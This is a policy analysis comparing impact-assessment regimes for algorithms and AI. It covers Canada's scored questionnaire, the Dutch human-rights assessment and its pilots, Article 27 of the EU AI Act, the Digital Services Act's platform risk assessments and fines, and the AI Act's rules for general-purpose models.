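If nobody on the team knows the answer to a question, the Secretariat instructs them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it has the opposite effect for risk questions. A department that doesn't know whether its vendor's algorithm is hard to explain would score as if the algorithm were easy to explain.

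The instruction may do little harm in the design phase, when many facts are unsettled and the department will have to answer again, but it is harder to justify in the second round. However, the 2025 wording offers an "unsure" option for some of the most important questions, including whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, and the department has to explain why it is unsure.

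Outside experts are supposed to catch mistakes in the answers. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the reviewer's first task is to compare the answers with the evidence and confirm the impact level. If something doesn't match, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers need at least five years' experience or an equivalent mix of education and work, and the Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for the review. An earlier version of the questionnaire, with around 80 questions, took at least 35 minutes to complete, according to the Government of Canada's online form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*.

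The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the Secretariat lists payment as a possible conflict of interest that the department must manage. The department can also publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review, and it writes the summary itself in consultation with the reviewer. Reviewers must keep the process confidential, so a reviewer who thought the summary was too positive would have few ways to make that known.

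More seriously, the score determines whether there is a reviewer at all. Level I systems need no peer review, so if a department underestimates its risks, or leaves out what it doesn't know, and ends up at Level I, no outside expert will see its answers before the public does. The deduction for mitigation can have the same result. A system with a raw score of 28 percent would get a reviewer at Level II, but enough mitigation points lower its score to 24 percent, which is Level I, and nobody has to check whether the department earned those points.

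### An assessment of an Employment Insurance model

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance, which pays benefits to Canadians who have lost their jobs. The department says the process gives priority to active claims. If a client asks about a file, officers go ahead with a recalculation, and a separate branch reviews contentious issues that the client has not declared.

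The model received 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, and the tool placed it at Level I. The requirements printed with the result match the 2023 directive, so the department probably used the questionnaire from that period. In a May 2024 copy of the questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set the maximum at 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. On that scale, the model scored 24 percent for risk and 63 percent for mitigation. The mitigation score was too low for the deduction, so the final score remained 30.

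As a result, the department did not need a peer review, a public notice or an analysis of the effects on different groups. That may be the right outcome for software that mainly puts files in order while officers handle the claims. But the model scored only slightly below Level II, where all three requirements apply. It would have reached that level with 33 points, or 26 percent, and a single "Yes" can be worth three points.

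Scores from different years are hard to compare. On the 2026 scale, 30 points would be 18 percent, well within Level I, and 29 mitigation points would be 38 percent. Readers need to know which version a department used to interpret its published scores.

### Revisions since 2019

An early version of the questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions and gave five scores: impact on individuals and entities, impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness, and complexity. Readers could see at once whether a system was risky because of its effects on people or because it was complicated. The later single score gives a clear rule for assigning levels, but readers have to go through the detailed results to see where the risk comes from.

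Between the May 2024 copy and the 2026 version, the number of scored questions rose from 85 to 106. The questions about the technology changed most. The system area had been a single question worth no points and is now worth 17, and the algorithm area went from 6 points to 15. Consultation, which a department could previously ignore with almost no effect on its score, went from 2 mitigation points to 10. The 80 percent threshold and the 15 percent deduction stayed the same.

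The directive has been amended in 2021, 2023 and 2025. In the 2021 text, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned a review every six months, which would have meant eight reviews by April 2023. The government had completed three by then, and the 2023 text changed the interval to two years.

The third review had the largest effect on the assessment. Over 30 groups took part, including universities, unions and the Canadian Human Rights Commission. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommended that departments publish each assessment and finish each peer review before the system goes into use, and the 2023 directive requires both. The amendments also introduced bias testing and the analysis of effects on different groups, and extended the directive's protection to federal employees as well as the public.

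The fourth review led to the amendments of 24 June 2025. The government's summary mentions, in general terms, more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Secretariat's 2024 draft was more detailed. It proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every occasion when an official overrode the system, and use these records to correct it. It also proposed that, before putting a system into use, departments send the Secretariat a summary of how it is fair, effective and transparent. Some of this survived, since the 2026 instructions require senior approval of assessments and refer to a second reporting duty that was not in the 2023 text.

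The draft would also have removed the duty to release government-owned source code and the option of publishing a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of hiring a reviewer. Removing the journal option would have closed a loophole, because a journal's referees may care whether a method is new but have little interest in whether a department answered its questionnaire correctly. Removing the source code duty would have made the systems less open, although AI Now had argued that outside researchers often need data about decisions more than the code.

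### Who checks compliance

The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance with the directive, maintains the questionnaire, and helps departments complete and publish it. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure it considers appropriate within the limits of the Financial Administration Act, the law on managing public money. The directive doesn't say that a department must stop using a system it has failed to assess, whereas American agencies must stop using a system when they miss OMB's minimum practices for it.

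The answers stay on the user's computer, and the government has no access to them until the department publishes or submits the result. Departments can run the questionnaire as often as they like, and the results page shows how the score was reached. Teams need this information to learn which features of their design are risky, but a team that wants to avoid Level III can also use it to find out which answers to change. The public sees only the final version.

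Outsiders have trouble detecting a missing assessment. If a department has published nothing about software it uses, the software may date from before April 2020, serve national security, or not affect anyone's rights, or the department may have obtained an exception from the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The 2023 directive does not require departments to publish a list of their systems or their reasons for treating one as out of scope, both of which AI Now's disclosure steps would have covered. The number of published assessments is therefore a poor measure of compliance without an independent inventory of systems to compare it with. AI Now also proposed a public comment period and a way to challenge the assessment, but the directive provides neither. People can contest only the decision in their own case.

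The team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, which traced how the criteria and scoring changed. On secrecy, the Secretariat says the questionnaire avoids sensitive details, so departments can sometimes publish assessments even of security systems.

AIGS Canada, an AI safety advocacy group, wants the government to go much further. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. It also asks for mandatory safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Departments would have to persuade a reader that their systems are safe, rather than select options on a questionnaire and add up the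 points. The government's summary of the June 2025 amendments includes monitoring but does not mention safety cases.

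## Fundamental-rights impact assessments in the Netherlands and the EU

In 2021 the Dutch government published an impact assessment for officials to complete before they use an algorithm. It takes them through the test that European judges use to decide whether the state has violated someone's rights, whereas Canada's questionnaire converts a system's risks into points. The EU's AI Act has since made fundamental-rights impact assessments (FRIAs) compulsory for some users of high-risk AI systems, but Article 27, which sets out this duty, contains only part of the test.

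### The Dutch assessment

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money, which ruined many of them. It used a model that scored applications for risk and treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible* cites the affair as an example of what the new assessment should prevent.

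The software was only one cause. For years officials and judges read the law as requiring parents who had made a small mistake to repay a whole year's benefit. Someone who assessed only the model might have caught the nationality factor but missed the repayment rule.

At the request of the interior ministry, Janneke Gerards, Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis of Utrecht University wrote the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA). Its English translation, published in 2022, has the title *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (FRAIA). A group of people with different jobs, such as lawyers, data specialists and programme managers, discusses the questions and writes down the answers. The questions come in four parts:

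- **Why:** the problem, the purpose and the legal basis
- **What:** the data and the algorithm
- **How:** the way officials will use the output, and who supervises them
- **Fundamental rights:** whether the algorithm infringes a right, and whether the infringement is justified

In the part on fundamental rights, the group works through seven questions:

1. Does the algorithm affect a fundamental right?
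2. Does a specific law already regulate the matter?
3. How serious is the infringement?
4. What goals does the algorithm serve?
5. Is the algorithm a suitable way to reach them?
6. Is it necessary, or would something less harmful do?
7. Are the goals important enough to justify the infringement?

An infringement of a fundamental right becomes a violation only if the state can't justify it. A tax office infringes people's privacy whenever it looks at their income, but the law allows this because the office couldn't do its job otherwise.

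Suppose a city wants to use electricity records to find people who claim a single person's benefit but live with a partner. The records reveal a lot about life at home, so the infringement of privacy is fairly serious. The goal is legitimate, and the records might well expose some fraud. But if the city could find the same people by checking its own address register, the plan fails the necessity test, however much money the electricity records would save.

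The group doesn't add up a score. If it concludes that the harm to rights is disproportionate, the organisation has reason to change or drop the algorithm. A favourable conclusion doesn't mean that the organisation should go ahead.

The FRAIA applies to any algorithm, including simple decision rules with no machine learning. The second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, February 2026), keeps this scope. Ahead of the AI Act, the Dutch cabinet said that all new high-risk AI and algorithms developed by the government must undergo a human-rights assessment, such as the FRAIA.

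### The pilots

The Dutch interior ministry commissioned two teams to try out the FRAIA with government organisations in 2023. One came from Utrecht University and the other from Rijks ICT Gilde, the government's own IT experts. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis et al., 2024) describes the results. Its table lists 15 pilots, although its text gives eight per team, which would make 16. Eight of the 15 took place in municipalities. The others included the tax authority, the military police, the education inspectorate and two provinces. The pilot at the non-profit Open State Foundation was unfinished when *FRAIA in action* was written.

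The ministry and the two teams first invited only municipalities. Too few applied, so they widened the invitation, but they still struggled to fill the places. Some organisations had no suitable algorithm, while others lacked staff or internal support.

Participants who had doubted the value of the exercise were "always positively surprised afterwards", according to the two teams. They liked hearing how colleagues in other jobs had made their choices, and outside developers said they had learned from the sessions too. One participant said the exercise had uncovered problems that the organisation needed to act on, some of them outside the project. Participants also found the exercise slow and hard to schedule.

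The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with between three and twenty people in the room. Many groups finished in that time, but several could not. Supervisors from Rijks ICT Gilde sometimes wanted to examine the quality of the data or the algorithm's performance more closely, but there was time to discuss them only in the abstract. The Utrecht team thought that the organisations could do this work afterwards. Both views are reasonable, but the group can't judge whether an algorithm is suitable or necessary without knowing how well it works, so its answers to those questions are guesses if nobody does the follow-up.

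Several organisations had not decided who would receive the finished document, or whether anyone would use it to make a decision. Others couldn't tell when an answer was good enough. Straatman and colleagues consider the FRAIA insufficient as a tool for accountability. They say that it "does not test; it facilitates", and warn that officials may treat it as a box to tick.

Participants also had trouble telling which of their systems needed an assessment. Some weren't sure whether a technology was an algorithm, or whether it affected anyone's rights. They asked for a quick preliminary scan, which Straatman and colleagues recommend. A scan would save time, but as with the lowest level of Canada's questionnaire, a mistake at that stage would mean that nobody looks more closely.

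In some pilots the group found no infringement of rights but did find ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible. The questions hadn't prompted those discoveries, so a less attentive moderator might have overlooked them.

The pilots are better evidence of what the FRAIA is like to use than of what it achieves. The participants had volunteered, and the evaluators mostly collected their impressions. Utrecht had developed the FRAIA, supervised about half of the pilots and helped to write the evaluation. Straatman and colleagues also made the feedback anonymous, so readers can't tell what any particular group concluded about its algorithm, or whether an organisation changed or abandoned one as a result.

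### What Article 27 requires

The AI Act treats a system as "high-risk" if its use appears in a list called Annex III, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Annex III covers uses in education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, among others. Article 27 concerns only systems on this list. It requires an assessment from these deployers:

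- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services, such as education, health care or social housing
- any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

1. the work processes in which it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use the system
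3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed about the system
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way for people to complain

In similar cases, a deployer can rely on its own earlier assessment or on one the provider carried out. It must update the assessment if the facts change during use.

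The list overlaps considerably with the FRAIA's questions about what the algorithm is and how officials will use it, but it has no equivalent of the questions about justification. The deployer doesn't have to say whether it considered an alternative, whether the system is necessary, or whether the benefits justify the harm. The sixth item is about responding to harm after it occurs, although the Act separately requires the provider to reduce the system's foreseeable risks to fundamental rights before selling it.

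The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and submits a completed template. The authority does not have to approve the assessment or reply. Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali*, an Italian commentary, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with no compulsory outside check. That is a fair description of Article 27, but the authority has general powers to investigate a system and order corrections, and a notification could prompt it to use them. Unlike a controller under the GDPR, a deployer whose FRIA shows a high remaining risk doesn't have to consult the authority before going ahead.

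### Who is left out

A ministry that uses software to screen job applicants has to carry out a FRIA, but a company that uses the same software doesn't, even though Annex III lists such software as high-risk. The applicants have the same interest in fair treatment in either case, and far more people apply to companies than to ministries. The main exception to this division between public and private is that banks and insurers have to carry out a FRIA, but only for the two uses in the list. The credit-scoring category doesn't cover AI that banks use to detect financial fraud.

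Article 27 excludes AI that operates critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, and AI in regulated products. A deployer also doesn't have to do an assessment if the provider concludes that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, wants regulators to apply the exemption narrowly and watch for misuse. It also wants them to interpret "AI" broadly, since less complex systems can discriminate too. The Dutch approach also covers software that only follows rules written by people, which generally falls outside the Act.

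*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards" and calls for public participation. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the assessment, notes that the Act's preamble suggests involving stakeholders. Article 27 itself doesn't require this, so a city could complete a valid FRIA of a welfare system without speaking to anyone who receives welfare.

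### The 2026 changes

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved the date for Annex III systems, and so for Article 27, to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed and doesn't depend on when technical standards are ready. CECU's paper and other guides written before the change still give August 2026.

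For systems that are already on the market or in use before December 2027, the rules differ between public and private deployers:

| System | When the duty applies |
|---|---|
| New high-risk system | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 |
| Existing system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or sooner after a significant change in design |
| Other existing system | Only after a significant change in design |

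A city that already uses a welfare model could thus wait until 2030 to assess it, and a bank may never have to assess its existing credit-scoring model. According to the preamble to the amendments, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring product in 2029 might argue that it does not have to assess it because the vendor first sold the product in 2027. That passage mainly concerns vendors, so a court might not extend it to the bank's duty to assess its own use. *AI Omnibus*, a critique by the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline.

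Lawmakers justified the delay mainly on the grounds that standards, guidance and national authorities were not yet in place. This is a better reason for postponing providers' technical duties than for postponing the FRIA, because a city can describe whom its welfare system affects without a European technical standard. But the city does need information from the provider about the system's risks, and the provider's duty to supply it also starts on the new date.

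The amendments also changed how a FRIA relates to a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Under the old text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets some of the requirements of Article 27. Under the new text, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The deployer must still produce a FRIA covering the same six items.

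A deployer that only copies its DPIA into its FRIA may miss some harms, because a DPIA deals with risks from processing personal data, while a FRIA covers all fundamental rights. The DPIA of a welfare system might thoroughly describe which records the city combines and who can see them, but it would be less likely to describe what happens to a family that loses its income for three months while an official investigates a false alarm.

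The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, must provide a template for the assessment. After the amendments, the template must allow deployers to refer to their DPIAs. So far there is only a draft, on which the Commission is collecting comments (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for public consultation on the template and for guidance on how to carry out the assessments. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities a five-phase procedure.

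The template will matter a great deal because deployers will submit the completed form to the authority. Article 27 doesn't require deployers to assess necessity or alternatives, but the AI Office could include questions about both in the template. Deployers might object that the Office was adding duties that lawmakers left out.

### Testing a welfare-fraud system

A Dutch court case about fraud detection shows how a rights test works in practice. From 2014, Dutch law allowed government bodies to combine 17 categories of data, including records on work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, in a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication). The software compared the records with a risk model and flagged people for possible fraud investigation. Privacy and human-rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued. In February 2020 the district court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated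 the right to private life, and the government did not appeal.

The FRAIA did not exist yet, but its questions fit the SyRI case closely. SyRI clearly affected a right, and a specific law authorised it. The infringement was serious because the system combined a great deal of personal information, and the authorities could keep a risk report for up to two years without routinely telling the person it concerned. The goal of fighting fraud was legitimate, and the court agreed that it was important.

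The court held that the legislation's goal, though important, did not justify the infringement without more openness and better safeguards. The State had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators, so people couldn't find out why SyRI might flag them, and the court couldn't check how it worked or verify the State's claim that the software was a simple decision tree. The judges were also concerned about discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

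A risk score that combined the severity and likelihood of harm with the benefits could have rated SyRI acceptable, even though the system was secret. An assessor could have rated the immediate harm as moderate, because a SyRI flag led to an investigation by a person. The chance that any one resident would suffer serious harm was probably low, and the possible savings for the state were large.

An assessment under Article 27 might not have revealed the problem either. Officials could have completed all six items for SyRI and still kept the model secret from the public. If the State was right about the decision tree, the system might not have counted as AI under the Act. But a FRIA doesn't make a system lawful. With or without one, the authorities would still have been bound by the right to private life, and the claimants could still have sued.

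### Low probabilities and large benefits

Risk is usually a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose a city checks 100,000 benefit recipients with a new system, and one in a thousand wrongly loses their income. An assessor might call this outcome "unlikely" because the chance is small for each recipient, but it would leave about 100 households with no money for rent. In a rights test, each household has its own claim, which the 99,900 correct outcomes don't offset. The city would have to explain why it couldn't have avoided those errors, for example by leaving payments in place until a person had checked the case.

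In a cost-benefit calculation, a large enough benefit can make up for any harm, whereas in a rights test the benefit counts only once the infringement is found to be suitable and necessary. If a less intrusive method would work as well, the state must use it, however much money the more intrusive one would save. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must also leave its essence intact, and no benefit can justify torture or degrading treatment.

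For most rights, though, a large benefit can justify a serious infringement. Courts, for example, allow the police to search homes and tap telephones under certain conditions. Weighing a goal against an infringement also takes judgement, and in a FRIA the organisation that wants the system makes that judgement. The State maintained in court that the SyRI legislation struck a fair balance. A points system is at least harder to skew, since officials have to give the same answer the same number of points. It also helps a government with hundreds of systems decide which to examine first, a need that participants in the Dutch pilot shared.

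Mantelero tries to combine the two approaches. In his model, the assessor first describes the system and its context, then analyses the risks, and finally plans measures against them. The assessor rates likelihood and severity separately for each right. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many of the people concerned are exposed to it, while severity depends on how grave the harm is and how hard it would be to overcome. The assessor rates both using levels such as "low" or "very high" and combines them in a grid. The assessor doesn't total the results across rights, so excellent privacy protection can't make up for discrimination.

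The European Commission has adopted similar principles in a method for EU-funded AI research. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, mild answers in one area can offset bad ones in another.

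Even when severity and likelihood are rated separately, whoever fills in the grid decides whether a very severe but unlikely harm counts as a medium or a high risk. The UN's human rights office advises companies to give severity more weight than likelihood, because a company that waits until a grave harm is probable may be too late to prevent it. An assessor could apply the same rule here, for instance by rating every very severe harm at least "high".

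### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, has its own assessment method, HUDERIA. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 to help governments apply the Council's new AI treaty, which requires them to assess and manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA is guidance, and governments can use another method.

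It has four elements:

- an analysis of the system's context, to find out what could go wrong and whether AI is appropriate at all
- a process for involving the people affected
- an assessment of the risks and impacts
- a plan for mitigation, which includes ways for people to seek redress

HUDERIA covers harms that are hard to describe as an infringement of one person's rights. For example, a recommendation system that shows each voter different false information could damage an election without violating any individual's rights in a way that a court would recognise. HUDERIA also puts more weight on the people affected than Article 27 does, as it has a whole element for involving them. The assessor considers how grave an impact would be, how many people it would reach, whether it would be reversible, and how probable it is. HUDERIA doesn't prescribe a formula for weighing these factors, so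 probability could still outweigh the other three.

### Publication

Most of these assessments are never published in full. In the Netherlands, members of the House of Representatives proposed publishing the results in the government's online Algorithm Register, and the Senate also asked for publication. The cabinet answered that organisations *can* publish the results there. Straatman and colleagues found that openness has drawbacks. A document meant for citizens has to avoid jargon and confidential details, while one that justifies a decision needs a full explanation. Officials may also speak less frankly in a group whose notes will appear online.

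Article 27 does not require publication either, but public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Journalists and campaigners can use these summaries as a starting point, although the authorities write them themselves. Police, migration and border authorities register in a non-public section and don't have to include the summary. These agencies are among those with the most power over people's lives, and the people they deal with are often the least able to complain. Banks and insurers don't have to publish any part of their assessments, so a rejected loan applicant can't find out what risks the bank saw in the system that scored the application.

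## How risk assessment was extended to platforms and general-purpose models

Canada's directive and the EU's fundamental-rights assessment both require the body that uses a system to study its effects. Although a welfare office can describe the families it deals with, no single user can describe the effects of a technology that hundreds of millions of people rely on. In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the companies behind the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Two years later the AI Act placed a similar duty on the developers of the most capable AI models.

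### Systemic risks on online platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These services include Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and shopping sites such as Amazon. Article 34 requires the companies to assess "any systemic risks" that stem from a service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

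Article 34 doesn't define "systemic risk". It lists four groups of risk that every assessment must cover:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, equal treatment and the rights of children
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

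For each risk, the company considers how severe and how probable the harm is, and how its own systems contribute to it. If a teenager watches a few videos about dieting and the app then shows her hundreds more, the assessment has to cover the algorithm that chose those videos as well as the people who made them.

Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, for example by changing the algorithm or hiring more moderators. American environmental law has no equivalent, since an agency may study a harm properly and then cause it anyway. The DSA thus combines a procedural duty to assess risks with a substantive duty to reduce them, though what counts as "reasonable" and "proportionate" is open to dispute.

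Article 37 also requires the company to pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. If the auditor finds fault, the company has a month to explain how it will respond. It then publishes the assessment and the audit report, leaving out any confidential material. AI Now had asked for both publication and outside review, but it wanted independent researchers to do the review, rather than auditors paid by the company. The DSA separately lets approved researchers request data from the platforms.

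### The published assessments

The first companies completed their assessments in 2023 but did not publish them until late 2024. A company typically rated how serious each risk would be without safeguards, described its safeguards, and then rated the risk that remained. The published reports included these ratings but seldom the data behind them. In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of European campaign groups, complained that the companies had concentrated on harmful posts and neglected the design choices that spread them.

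The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, reports every year on the most common risks. Its first report, published in late 2025, covered illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, dangerous or counterfeit products, and the addictive side of social media, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE. The Board relied on data from the platforms and judged their handling of the risks to be generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms*.

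That judgement was generous, given the source of the data. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique focused on social media, urges the Board to examine the companies' assessments critically and to draw on research by academics and civil-society groups. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, a study for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, found that outside researchers could contribute evidence on possible cases even without a definition of "systemic risk", and that most of their difficulties were practical.

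By the third round, in late 2026, some auditors were openly contradicting their clients. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive them to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, rated fraud on its platform as "very low", but FTI found that it had not shown that its safeguards against illegal products were effective enough.

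However, many auditors declined to judge matters that regulators were already investigating, because they could not see the regulators' evidence. Deloitte's audit of Shein, another Chinese shopping site, left out seven areas, and KPMG could not assess how TikTok protects minors. The public has to wait for the regulator's findings in these areas, sometimes for years.

The reports have also become harder to compare. Meta changed how it ranks risks and merged its assessments of Facebook and Instagram into one, which cut the number of pages by 45 percent. TikTok, Bing and others changed their scoring too. A reader who sees a lower rating than last year's may not be able to tell whether the risk fell or the scoring changed.

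### Fines for poor assessments

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine, €120 million against X, for misleading account badges and a lack of openness about advertising and data. On 28 May 2026 it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for the poor quality of its risk assessment.

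The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults the Commission found in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also did not properly examine whether its recommendations, or the influencers it pays to promote products, helped illegal products spread.

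To test the second point, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products on Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had detachable parts that could choke a child. The regulator thus collected its own evidence and compared it with the company's, whereas a judge reviewing an American environmental statement would normally defer to the agency's predictions. Temu disagreed with the decision. In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to improve, which includes an analysis tailored to its own platform and "reliable metrics" for its safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*. The company must also produce an interim assessment within four months.

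In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching its duties to assess and mitigate risks. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, the Commission found that AliExpress's assessment had never realistically checked whether it had enough moderators for the workload, and had relied on a single measure that did not show whether illegal listings were appearing or reappearing in a modified form. On mitigation, it found that flagged products stayed on sale for weeks and penalised sellers kept trading. AliExpress plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*), so the EU's courts may yet rule on how thorough an assessment has to be.

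According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German newspaper report, the Commission had made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies by early December 2026. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still answer. In one from November, the Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm affects users' well-being. Another, from 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that, in the Commission's view, Meta did not properly assess the risk of such scams, including those that use AI to impersonate public figures.

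Both fines for poor risk assessments concern illegal goods, which are the easiest of the DSA's risks to check. A laboratory can test a charger, but nobody has an equally simple test for damage to elections or freedom of expression. The Commission has not yet shown in a final decision that it can enforce a standard for those risks.

### Two duties in Parliament's version of the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the DSA became law. The draft focused on AI systems with particular uses, such as sorting job applications, and placed most duties on the companies that sell them. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models (Gil Gasiola, 2025, *The GPAI Code of Practice*). It also lacked a requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights, which Mantelero credits the European Parliament with adding.

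OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still working on the EU AI Act. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and tried to cover both the developers and the deployers of AI systems.

Article 29a would have required nearly all deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. They would have had to verify that the use complied with fundamental-rights law, identify harms to marginalised people, consider effects on the environment, and make a detailed plan to reduce the harms. A deployer that could not devise such a plan could not have used the system. Larger deployers would also have had to notify groups representing the people affected, involve them as far as possible, and give bodies such as equality authorities six weeks to respond.

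Article 28b covered providers of foundation models, Parliament's term for models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Before release, every provider had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It could do this through testing, design and the involvement of independent experts. It had to document the risks it could not remove and describe them when it registered the model in a public EU database.

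Negotiations with the member states narrowed both texts. Article 29a became Article 27, which covers fewer deployers and omits the duty to refrain and the consultation period. In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed Article 28b and argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct, fearing that binding rules on the models themselves would hold back European developers. The following month, the negotiators settled on two tiers of obligations. All providers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only providers of models "with systemic risk" must assess and reduce risks to society.

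| | DSA, Articles 34 to 37 | Parliament's Article 28b | AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Platforms and search engines with 45 million or more EU users | Providers of all foundation models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Which risks | Four listed groups | Foreseeable risks to six listed interests | Risks that meet the definition of "systemic risk" |
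| Outside check | Yearly independent audit | Independent experts, as one suggested method | None required |
| Publication | Assessment and audit report | Summary in an EU database | None required |

The last column describes the Act itself. The Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can carry out Article 55, adds to it.

### The legal definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act lists much the same interests as Parliament did. It defines a systemic risk as one that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The environment, democracy and the rule of law no longer appear by name, although "society as a whole" could include them.

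The bigger change is that a listed risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model to the products that other companies build on it. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 28b would have required a developer to deal with any foreseeable discrimination by its model, whereas the final text requires this only if the risk also meets these conditions.

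Article 51 determines which models fall into the upper tier. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would reach that total in less than 12 days. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold if their capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as the number of business users, and it can change the threshold.

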